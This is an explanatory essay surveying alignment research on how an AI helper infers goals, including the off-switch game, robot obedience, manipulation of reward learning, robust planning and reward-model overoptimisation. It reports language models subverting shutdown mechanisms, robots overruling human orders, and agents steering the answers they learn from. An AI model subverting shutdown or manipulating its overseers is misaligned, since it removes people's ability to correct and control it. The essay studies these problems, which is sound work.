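A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would prefer to leave the switch alone.

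"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that is considering one action. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows how good the action would be for her, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its value. The paper proves that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

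Suppose the helper proposes vegetable beds, and the gardener can allow them or keep the garden unchanged. Compared with the unchanged garden, the beds gain 70 points if the goal is food, gain 15 if it is beauty and lose 30 if it is wildlife. Planting them immediately gains 28 points on average. If the helper waits for the gardener's decision, a perfectly rational gardener will stop the beds only if the goal is wildlife, so the average gain is 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 15 = 34 points, which is 6 more than planting immediately.

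That advantage disappears quickly if the gardener makes mistakes. If the gardener makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting gains 34 − 40e, which is less than 28 once e exceeds 15 per cent. In the earlier example, an answer that was wrong 30 per cent of the time was still well worth having, because the helper could weigh it against its other evidence. Here the helper has to accept the gardener's decision about the switch.

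Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors assume that the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S measures how sharply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, averaged over the robot's beliefs. C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human when it is uncertain, and less when the human is prone to error. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

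A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but the robot would then be less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

### Less competence, less deference

Because the gardener is only moderately competent, the helper has inferred several candidate goals and has less reason to defer to her. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and can disobey them. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot does better on average by inferring what the human wants and sometimes disobeying.

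Suppose the gardener, who is right 70 per cent of the time, answers "food", then "food" again, then "beauty". If the errors are independent, the probability that the goal is food is now 81 per cent. The helper should plant vegetable beds, although an obedient helper would follow the latest answer and plant a meadow.

In the simulations by Milli and her co-authors, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. The less rational the human was, the more the robot eventually gained by using its own judgment. But that gain took longer to reach, because noisier orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants. So early on, a helper has less basis for overruling an incompetent person than a competent one.

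This argument works only if the robot's model of human error is right. If the gardener says "food" every time because of a mistaken belief about what a garden is for, asking again will make the helper more confident but no more accurate. Milli and her co-authors found that a robot is less fragile if it simply acts on whichever goal best explains the orders so far. This robot behaves the same even if it is wrong about how noisy the human is, provided the errors have the assumed form, and it follows the first order whenever any other goal-inferring robot would. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over goals, has neither property.

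Benavoli and colleagues obtained similar results for a robot that learns from a person's choices between options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had already treated the robot's uncertainty as part of a formal game. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational human in that game deliberately minimises her own utility, and that the robot never learns her preferences. In their version, the human makes mistakes mainly when two options are close in value. Deferring to a fallible human is never optimal if the robot has no uncertainty, and otherwise is optimal only when the robot's uncertainty outweighs her errors.

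Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations, each showing the robot 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they only approximated it. They also show that if communication carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that people who want to stay in charge shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages.

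### When each side knows something different

A helper may not fully defer to even a perfectly rational person if it has information that she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values.

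| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks permission only when the code is modern. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and the human then knows from the request that the code is modern.

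Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can defer less when the human knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. Letting the assistant send short messages can also lead it to defer less, but if it can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again.

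A garden helper that has tested the soil should therefore report the result along with its proposal. Garber and colleagues assume a rational human, free feedback and a single decision, so they don't show how much control a fallible gardener would keep.

### A helper with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Until recently, researchers had solved these games only for problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. Each correct block earns both of them one point, and each incorrect block loses them one.

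With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated person, it built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the actions the person needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3 per cent. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when a person removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

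The results depended on a realistic model of human competence. A simulated person trained only to maximise reward predicted real people's actions badly and finished 96 per cent of the house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions, and finished 44 per cent in the same time.

So a helper can cope with an enormous number of candidates if it has good data on how people act. But each participant had one definite goal, set by a blueprint they could check at any time. Gardeners have no blueprint, and it would be much harder to collect data that separates their mistakes from their goals.

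### When the true goal is missing

Critics object that deference based on uncertainty is temporary. Once the helper has learned all it can from the gardener, it has no reason to defer, even if its conclusion is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues noted a related problem in the off-switch game, where a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how uncertain the robot is and where it can get its information.

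The danger is greatest when the list of candidates omits the true goal. Suppose the gardener really wants an open lawn where grandchildren can play, and tells the helper to leave the garden alone. The mixed plot beats the unchanged garden under all three candidates (food, beauty and wildlife), so the helper treats the order as a mistake. Repeating the order doesn't help, because that only shifts weight among candidates that all favour overruling the gardener. Milli and her co-authors prove more generally that a robot of this kind follows an order only if it is best under at least one of the robot's candidates.

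In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) re-examines deference in a more general model, where the robot's reward function can be wrong. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that a robot with an incomplete model can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

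One reply is to lengthen the list of candidate goals, or to reserve some weight for "something else". Suppose the helper gives 5 per cent of the weight to an unknown goal under which the mixed plot would lose 100 points, and expects the gardener to give a mistaken order 10 per cent of the time. The helper favours the mixed plot at first, but after one order to leave the garden alone, the unknown goal has 32 per cent of the weight and the helper obeys. This result depends on the invented loss of 100 points. With a loss of 50, the helper would still overrule the gardener after the first order.

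Milli and her co-authors also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its candidate utility functions can explain the orders. If they often can't, the robot should assume that its model is missing something and continue to obey. In their tests, a trial of ten orders improved the results when the model was missing features and didn't worsen them otherwise.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes another approach, which is to modify a goal so that the agent accepts later changes to it. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect, so it can't earn more by using the action to block a change. The method doesn't rely on uncertainty, so a helper built this way could accept a correction even when it was sure the gardener was wrong.

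### Steering the answers

A helper that learns from answers may also try to influence them. Suppose it measures its success by whichever goal the gardener names at the end. A meadow scores 70 if the gardener wants beauty, but 100 if the helper persuades the gardener to say "wildlife".

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this in a small grid world. The agent is supposed to learn from its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching a pile of money earns 10 points if the answer is "banker", and reaching a stethoscope earns 1 point if it is "doctor". Each step loses the agent 0.1 points. Until the agent asks, it gives the two careers equal weight.

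In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent learns in training that asking leads to this answer. It therefore avoids asking and goes straight for the money, which it values at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It scores −0.1 when judged by the career its parents would have chosen, while going to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the agent makes a special trip to ask the mother.

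Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. An agent can still manipulate a process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it normally wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it will want its opponent to win instead. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. They therefore define a stricter standard, *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the goal depends only on facts that the agent can't change.

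Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning meets this standard in principle, because the human's reward function is fixed before the game begins. The helper therefore treats an answer as evidence about the goal. If the helper pressed the gardener so hard that the answer would be "wildlife" whatever the truth, it would learn nothing from the answer, and its expected result would fall from 71.5 back to 58. For other learning processes, Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest using the answer the person would have given if the agent had followed some fixed default policy.

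Both solutions require a correct account of where the answers come from. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The obvious remedy for an incomplete list of candidates, letting people correct it later, therefore has this problem.

Influence is also harder to rule out if the person's preferences can change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows them to change from round to round, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before the game starts. It proves that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn to help. Even an assistant that shares the person's goals completely may prefer to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues show that giving her more information can make the outcome worse if she doesn't consider why the assistant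 is asking.

### What asking cannot settle

Asking works best for someone like Ruth, who wants only food and can say so. Once the helper is sure of her goal, it no longer needs a common scale for the three candidates. Until then, the scale affects even the decision to ask, because doubling the wildlife column raises the value of knowing the goal from 30 points to 40.

Suppose Tom wants food, beauty and wildlife. If he has to name a single goal each time he is asked, he might say "food" four times, "beauty" four times and "wildlife" twice. A helper that assumes he has one goal and names it correctly 70 per cent of the time will cut its weight on wildlife from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. It will conclude that he wants either food alone or beauty alone, and treat his other answers as mistakes. It would do better to ask how much of one goal he would give up for another.

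He may have no answer to that either. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options they can't rank will look irrational, because they may choose differently each time. The off-switch results would then give the helper a reason to defer less, even though the person has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues propose to let people decline to choose, and to infer several utility functions instead of one. From 100 choices of this kind, their program recovered both of a simulated person's utility functions, except for differences that wouldn't affect the choices. A helper could learn from these functions that two goals conflict, but not how to act on the conflict.

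Nadia, who is unsure whether animals matter morally, can tell the helper how unsure she is but not whether they matter. If a gardener's goal is indeterminate, there is no answer to find. A gardener who says "food" may be deciding on the spot, and might have said "beauty" if the helper had worded the question differently. The helper's wording then affects the goal, even if unintentionally.

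## Rules that guard against the worst candidates

If asking questions doesn't settle the gardener's goal, the helper still has to choose a plan. It could look for one that turns out acceptably whichever candidate is right. Kosoy suggested either choosing arbitrarily among the candidates or using a risk-averse method. Decision theory offers several such methods, and she didn't say which one she meant.

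### Three cautious rules

Under *maximin*, the helper picks the plan whose lowest score under any candidate is highest. Under *minimax regret*, it picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where a plan's regret under a candidate is how far it scores below the best plan for that candidate. For example, if the goal is beauty, vegetable beds score 45 and the meadow, the best plan, scores 70, so the beds have a regret of 25.

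| Plan | Lowest score | Regret if food | Regret if beauty | Regret if wildlife | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable beds | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed plot | 50 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Unchanged | 30 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Meadow | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both rules select the mixed plot without using the weights. *Conditional value at risk*, which does use them, is a plan's average score over its worst cases, up to a chosen share of the probability, here 20 per cent. Vegetable beds get 0, because their worst 20 per cent is exactly the case in which the gardener wants wildlife. The mixed plot gets 50, because its worst 20 per cent falls within the beauty case. The unchanged garden gets 30 and the meadow 0.

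A helper can blend this figure with the plain average. If the plain average gets a share λ of the blend, vegetable beds score 58λ, because their bad cases add nothing. The mixed plot scores

55λ + 50(1 − λ) = 50 + 5λ.

The beds score higher only if 58λ is more than 50 + 5λ, which requires λ above 50/53, or about 94 per cent. So a little caution is enough to change the helper's choice, because the mixed plot averages only three points less and scores 50 in its worst case instead of 0.

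### A candidate with almost no weight

A serious weakness of maximin is that a single candidate can decide what the helper does, however small its weight. Suppose the helper adds a fourth candidate, with a weight of 0.001, that gives 40 points to the unchanged garden and 0 to every other plan. All three new plans now have a lowest score of 0, while the unchanged garden's is still 30, so a maximin helper does nothing. Yet the mixed plot beats the unchanged garden by at least 20 points under each of the other three candidates, which together hold 99.9 per cent of the weight.

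A prior that favours simple goals still gives some weight to every utility function a computer can calculate, and for any plan, some of those functions give it a terrible score. If the helper considered all of them, every plan would have an equally bad worst case, and maximin would give no guidance.

The other two rules hold up better. The fourth candidate gives the mixed plot a regret of 40, which is below its existing maximum of 45, so a minimax regret helper still plants it. It would stop doing so if the fourth candidate gave the unchanged garden more than 70 points. The mixed plot's conditional value at risk barely moves, falling from 50 to

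(0.001 × 0 + 0.199 × 50) / 0.2 = 49.75.

An unlikely disaster can still dominate conditional value at risk, because averaging over only the worst 20 per cent makes each bad case count five times as much as in the plain average. If the fourth candidate gave every new plan −4,000 points, a helper using only this measure would leave the garden alone. A helper using the plain average would do so only if that score fell to about −28,000.

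The helper could instead ignore candidates below some threshold, such as a weight of 1 per cent. But then a candidate with a weight of 1.1 per cent could block a plan on its own, though it would be ignored at 0.9 per cent. Changing the programming language can easily double or halve a weight, so the helper's decision could depend on the language.

*Quantile Maximization* instead sets out a rule with a threshold on probability, in which a person judges each action by a chosen quantile of its possible results. The lowest quantile gives maximin, and the highest considers only the best case. At the 10 per cent quantile, the mixed plot again scores 50 and wins, and the fourth candidate makes no difference. However, a plan with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would look no worse than one with a 5 per cent chance of mild disappointment. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization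 for Imitation Learning*, chose conditional value at risk partly for this reason. Conditional value at risk also makes the best policy much easier to compute.

### Zero points and safe baselines

The candidates' units affect the decision under both a weighted average and maximin, but their zero points affect it only under maximin. If we subtract 60 from every number in the wildlife column, the column still represents the same goal. But the lowest scores become −60 for vegetable beds, −5 for the mixed plot, −30 for the unchanged garden and 0 for the meadow, so the helper now plants a meadow.

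Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences within each column. The units still matter, though. If we multiply the wildlife column by k, minimax regret picks the mixed plot when k is between 0.4 and about 2.2, the vegetable beds when k is lower, and the meadow when k is higher. Plain averaging picked the mixed plot only when k was between about 1.27 and 1.78. So minimax regret is less sensitive to the scale in this example, but the helper still needs a way to set the scale, such as the normalisation methods discussed earlier.

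A maximin helper can set each candidate's zero point by measuring every plan against a baseline. If the baseline is the unchanged garden, only the mixed plot scores above zero under all three original candidates, so the helper chooses it whatever units we use.

The choice of baseline then matters a lot, because the helper will depart from it only for a plan that is better under every candidate. Suppose the baseline is the vegetable beds the helper has already planted. Every other plan is worse if the goal is food, so the helper keeps the beds. The baseline therefore has to be safe, and doing nothing isn't always safe. If the helper is driving a car and is unsure where its passenger wants to go, letting go of the steering wheel could cause a crash.

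### Robots that plan for the worst case

Early experiments tested these ideas on small problems. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot whose designer forgets something important when writing its reward function. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. If two possible goals call for the same behaviour there, the robot can't tell from the written reward which one the designer wants.

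The robot learned on a map that was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with a target to reach. The researchers then moved it to a map that was 5 per cent lava. The designer had never thought about lava, so any value for lava fitted the written reward equally well. The robot sampled reward functions that fitted the written reward and chose the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

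The cautious robot entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. In another version, one sensor registered lava as the target and another registered it as grass, and the cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target. Caution also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the methods did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

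Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of baseline considerably affected the results. They tried the robot's starting position, its average behaviour in training, and a measure of the total reward available. Average training behaviour worked best, probably because the new map usually had a route similar to the old ones. They also noted that the robot avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer further questions would be important.

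Hadfield-Menell later pointed out that the worst case in a limited sample tends to lie near a low percentile of all the possibilities, and that the percentile depends on the sample size. A small sample therefore tends to exclude unlikely candidates, even though nobody set a threshold. A candidate with a weight of 0.001 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 100, but an 86 per cent chance in a sample of 2,000. So a helper that uses this method may become more cautious just because a faster computer lets it draw a larger sample.

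Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid such excessive caution, which they compared to that of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Their method maximises a blend of the average reward and the conditional value at risk. In their first test, an agent had to decide when to replace parts in an ageing machine. Doing nothing was cheaper on average, but carried a small chance of a very large loss, which grew as the machine aged. The agent considered 2,000 sampled reward functions and defined the bad cases as the worst 1 per cent. When it maximised only the average, it never replaced anything. When it considered only the bad cases, it sometimes replaced parts when the machine was middle-aged and always did in the last of the machine's four stages. Blends of the two greatly improved the results in the bad cases and only slightly lowered the average reward.

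The second test was closer to the garden example. A demonstrator crossed a grid on white squares and avoided red ones, without showing how bad the red squares were. An agent that maximised the average took a short cut through red. Another agent measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's, and avoided red completely when it considered only the worst 5 per cent of cases. This agent took short cuts more readily as the plain average got a larger share of the blend. The method beat both a pure worst-case method and a standard method that ignores risk, on average reward and in the bad cases. The pure worst-case method put so much weight on matching the demonstrator that its agent moved partly at random and didn't always finish quickly.

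A helper that uses the demonstrator as its baseline can still do better than the demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that such an agent can imitate the person where it is uncertain and improve on them where it is confident. In the gardener's case, the helper might water more reliably, which serves all three goals, and leave the hedge alone.

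### Staying close to trusted behaviour

*Quantilization*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, is a form of caution that doesn't require a list of worst cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. The agent's utility function leaves out something important, and the harder the agent maximises it, the more likely it is to find a plan that exploits the omission.

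A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as things a person might ordinarily do. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q of the distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, while a search for the most extreme apple might turn up only bad ones.

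If an action has probability p in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most p/q, which limits the risk of harm. Suppose that four of the 1,024 gardening policies would poison the neighbour's well, a harm missing from every candidate utility function. A random policy does this with probability 4/1,024, or 0.4 per cent. If the helper draws from the best sixteenth, or 64 policies, the risk is at most 4/64, or about 6 per cent. If it draws from the best 1/128, or eight policies, the risk could be as high as 50 per cent. If it always takes the top policy, the risk could be 100 per cent.

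So the protection weakens as the helper becomes more selective. The gardener ranks eighth for food, so a helper that ranks policies by food must draw from the best eight to be sure of doing at least as well. When it starts from random policies, matching even a moderately competent person removes most of the protection. Starting from the gardener's own habits in past seasons would be better. Those almost never poison wells, and picking from the best quarter of them would at most quadruple the risk. But the gardener has never planted a mixed plot, so a helper limited to those habits couldn't plant one either, and couldn't be the superimitator that Kosoy wants.

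*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how hard a system optimises weakens all of its planning, including the useful parts, and doesn't expect the added safety to be worth the lost performance.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show that worst-case planning can itself lead a system to stay near trusted behaviour. Their agent has a proxy reward and a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving. It assumes only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy encounters. It then maximises the lowest value that any such reward could give. If the true reward meets this assumption, its improvement over the reference policy is at least

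r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(D − E²).

E is the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's. D measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes. Suppose r is 0.6 and E is 1. If D is 1.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. If D is 2, the bound is −0.2, so the true reward might fall.

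The formula covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes reaches. In other situations, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy. Its average reward was also higher and steadier across a wide range of correlations.

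### When every model makes the same mistake

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With enough training, the language model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the scores differ.

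*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest score across several models trained on different parts of the data. It first subtracts each model's average score on data not used to train it, which gives the models a common zero point. It also penalises the final system for moving away from a reference policy.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested combined reward models over four rounds of training. In each round they collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and retrained the language model. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges. They compared four ways of using the reward models: relying on only the latest one, taking the mean score of all the models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the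 models' parameters. Pooling the preference data from every round greatly improved the results, but slight over-optimisation remained after four rounds whichever options they chose.

The likely reason is that the models share errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all the models in an ensemble may be wrong in the same way about answers unlike those in their training data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal such an error. If every model overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better, so disagreement between models shows only the errors they don't share.

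In the garden example, suppose the helper misjudges the soil and scores the mixed plot 20 points too high under every candidate. The plot's average score rises from 55 to 75 and its lowest from 50 to 70. The candidates disagree about the plot no more than before, so a maximin helper overrates it by as much as a helper that averages.

Adding more models doesn't help much if they tend to make the same mistakes. The mean score of J equally noisy models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is as reliable as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 5/3 independent ones, and adding more never makes them equivalent to more than two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real models were equivalent to about 1.5. Their upper bound on how far the winning answer is overrated grows with the number of answers searched.

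Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and each method picked the answer it rated highest. Using the lowest score led to a correct answer on 13 problems, using the mean score on 12, and using the best single model on 9. None of the methods was clearly better or worse than the mean. Only about 3 per cent of the language model's answers were correct, so the test could have missed a real difference, but it provides no evidence that taking the lowest score is worth the effort.

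### Is caution justified?

If the weights are probabilities, the average already takes the bad cases into account, so it is unclear why the helper should be cautious. If the goal could only be food or beauty, with equal odds, vegetable beds would average 72.5. The 20 per cent chance that the goal is wildlife lowers this to 58. Choosing the mixed plot because of that chance seems to count it twice. A helper that did this for 1,000 gardeners in the same position would lose about 3,000 points in total.

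One reply is that the scores may not reflect how bad it is to fail someone completely. A candidate utility function reflects the gardener's attitude to risks such as frost, but not to the risk that the helper has misunderstood the goal. A helper that treats total failure as especially bad can adjust the common scale to reflect this and still maximise an average. For example, if it averages the square roots of the scores, the mixed plot gets 7.4 and vegetable beds get 6.7.

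Another argument for caution starts from doubts about the weights. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn can explain this preference, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. One way to model it is to judge each option by its lowest expected value across a set of probability distributions.

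The helper has good reason to use a set, because its weights depend on an assumption about how often people make mistakes. The table shows each plan's average under the three assumptions compared earlier, in which the chance that the person follows the r-th best policy is proportional to 1/r, 1/r² or 1/√r.

| Plan | 1/r | 1/r² | 1/√r | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable beds | 58.0 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
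| Mixed plot | 55.0 | 56.4 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Unchanged | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Meadow | 48.0 | 34.3 | 54.4 | 34.3 |

The mixed plot has the highest minimum, so an ambiguity-averse helper plants it. The candidate with a weight of 0.001 is no longer a problem, because it can lower the mixed plot's average by only about 0.06 points as long as no assumption gives it more than 0.001 weight.

A critic could answer that the helper should average over the three assumptions too, in which case vegetable beds would win again, by about 60 to 55. Kosoy rejects this kind of averaging in her work on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of agents that maximise their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview, she argues that averaging over the set loses the guarantee that makes the set useful. A worst-case agent gets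 at least the expected utility it planned for if the truth lies anywhere in the set, whereas an agent that averages has a guarantee only if the truth matches something in its prior. In her example, such an agent assumes that a sequence it doesn't understand is random. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may also fail to learn about a separate sequence that it could otherwise have understood.

Kosoy was discussing uncertainty about the environment, but the argument also applies to goals. The mixed plot averages at least 54.3 under any blend of the three sets of weights. If the helper allows every possible set of weights, the rule becomes ordinary maximin, and the guarantee falls to 50. Tom wants all three things, and this guarantee means that the mixed plot scores at least 50 for him whatever proportions he wants them in, provided that the common scale is right.

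The helper may also distrust its list of candidates, either because the true goal could be missing or because the same error could affect them all. Either concern is a good reason for caution, but not for maximin, which considers only the candidates on the list. Staying near trusted behaviour makes more sense, because it limits the harm from mistakes that can't be detected by examining the candidates. The helper then has to decide how far to trust its inferences, which it can't determine from the candidates' scores. In the example from Liu and colleagues' formula, where D is 1.25, the guaranteed improvement disappears if r is below about 0.45. To estimate r, the helper would need outside evidence of what the gardener wants, such as the gardener's reaction to a small trial bed.

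## Bargaining and voting among the candidates

People who share a garden but want different things from it can bargain or vote. A helper can use either method by imagining a representative for each candidate goal, who cares only about that goal and has influence equal to its weight. In the garden example, the food and beauty representatives each have 40 per cent of the influence, and the wildlife representative has 20 per cent. These methods are attractive because the gardener's behaviour doesn't reveal a common scale for comparing the goals, and both can work without one.

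### Striking a bargain

A plan is *Pareto efficient* if no other available plan is better for one representative and at least as good for the rest. The unchanged garden is inefficient because the mixed plot is better for all three. Vegetable beds, the mixed plot and the meadow are all efficient, so the representatives still have to bargain over which of these to choose.

What they will accept depends on the *disagreement point*, the result if they fail to agree. Suppose that result is that the garden stays as it is. The three new plans have these gains and losses compared with leaving the garden unchanged.

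| Plan | Food | Beauty | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable beds | +70 | +15 | −30 |
| Mixed plot | +30 | +20 | +25 |
| Meadow | −30 | +40 | +70 |

The wildlife representative would refuse the vegetable beds, and the food representative would refuse the meadow. All three could accept the mixed plot or some lotteries. For example, a fair coin toss between the beds and the meadow has expected gains of 20 for food, 27.5 for beauty and 20 for wildlife.

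In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the option with the largest product of gains. The *weighted Nash bargaining solution* first raises each gain to the power of that party's weight. In the garden, the helper would maximise

(food gain)^0.4 × (beauty gain)^0.4 × (wildlife gain)^0.2.

This comes to 24.6 for the mixed plot and 22.7 for the coin toss, and no other lottery beats the mixed plot either. Dividing each candidate's gains by its gain from the mixed plot (30 points for food, 20 for beauty and 25 for wildlife) shows why. The weighted average gain is then 1 for the mixed plot, 0.99 for the beds and 0.96 for the meadow, so no lottery can average more than 1. The weighted product is never larger than the weighted average, so no lottery's product can exceed 1, which is the mixed plot's product.

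Rescaling a candidate doesn't change how the options rank. Doubling the wildlife column doubles every wildlife gain, which multiplies every option's product by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and leaves their order the same. Shifting a candidate's zero point doesn't change the gains, because each gain is a difference between two scores. Unlike the weighted average, this bargain leads to the mixed plot whatever the scale for wildlife.

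### Choosing the disagreement point

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) applied Nash's bargaining solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, treating the theories as the bargainers. They found no obviously correct disagreement point, because theories don't really bargain and there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree.

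They suggest that the disagreement point could be doing nothing, or could give each party the lowest score available to it. It could also be the random dictator lottery that Armstrong used for normalisation, which follows one party picked at random by weight. The choice makes a large difference in the garden if the helper may use lotteries.

| Disagreement point | Result of the bargain |
|---|---|
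| Unchanged garden | Mixed plot |
| Each candidate's lowest score under any plan | Beds 51%, meadow 49% |
| Each candidate's lowest score under any efficient plan | Beds 40%, meadow 60% |
| Random dictator | Beds 40%, meadow 60% |

The representatives agree on the mixed plot only if the garden would otherwise stay unchanged. If a random dictator lottery would decide instead, the representatives for beauty and wildlife can each expect 60 points. They refuse the mixed plot because it would give them only 50 and 55 points, respectively.

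Using the lowest score under any plan also has the drawback that a useless plan can change the result. If someone suggests covering the garden with gravel, as in the earlier example, the lowest score for beauty falls from 30 to −30. The bargain then becomes an 89 per cent chance of the mixed plot and an 11 per cent chance of vegetable beds, although no candidate favours gravel. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to count only the efficient plans.

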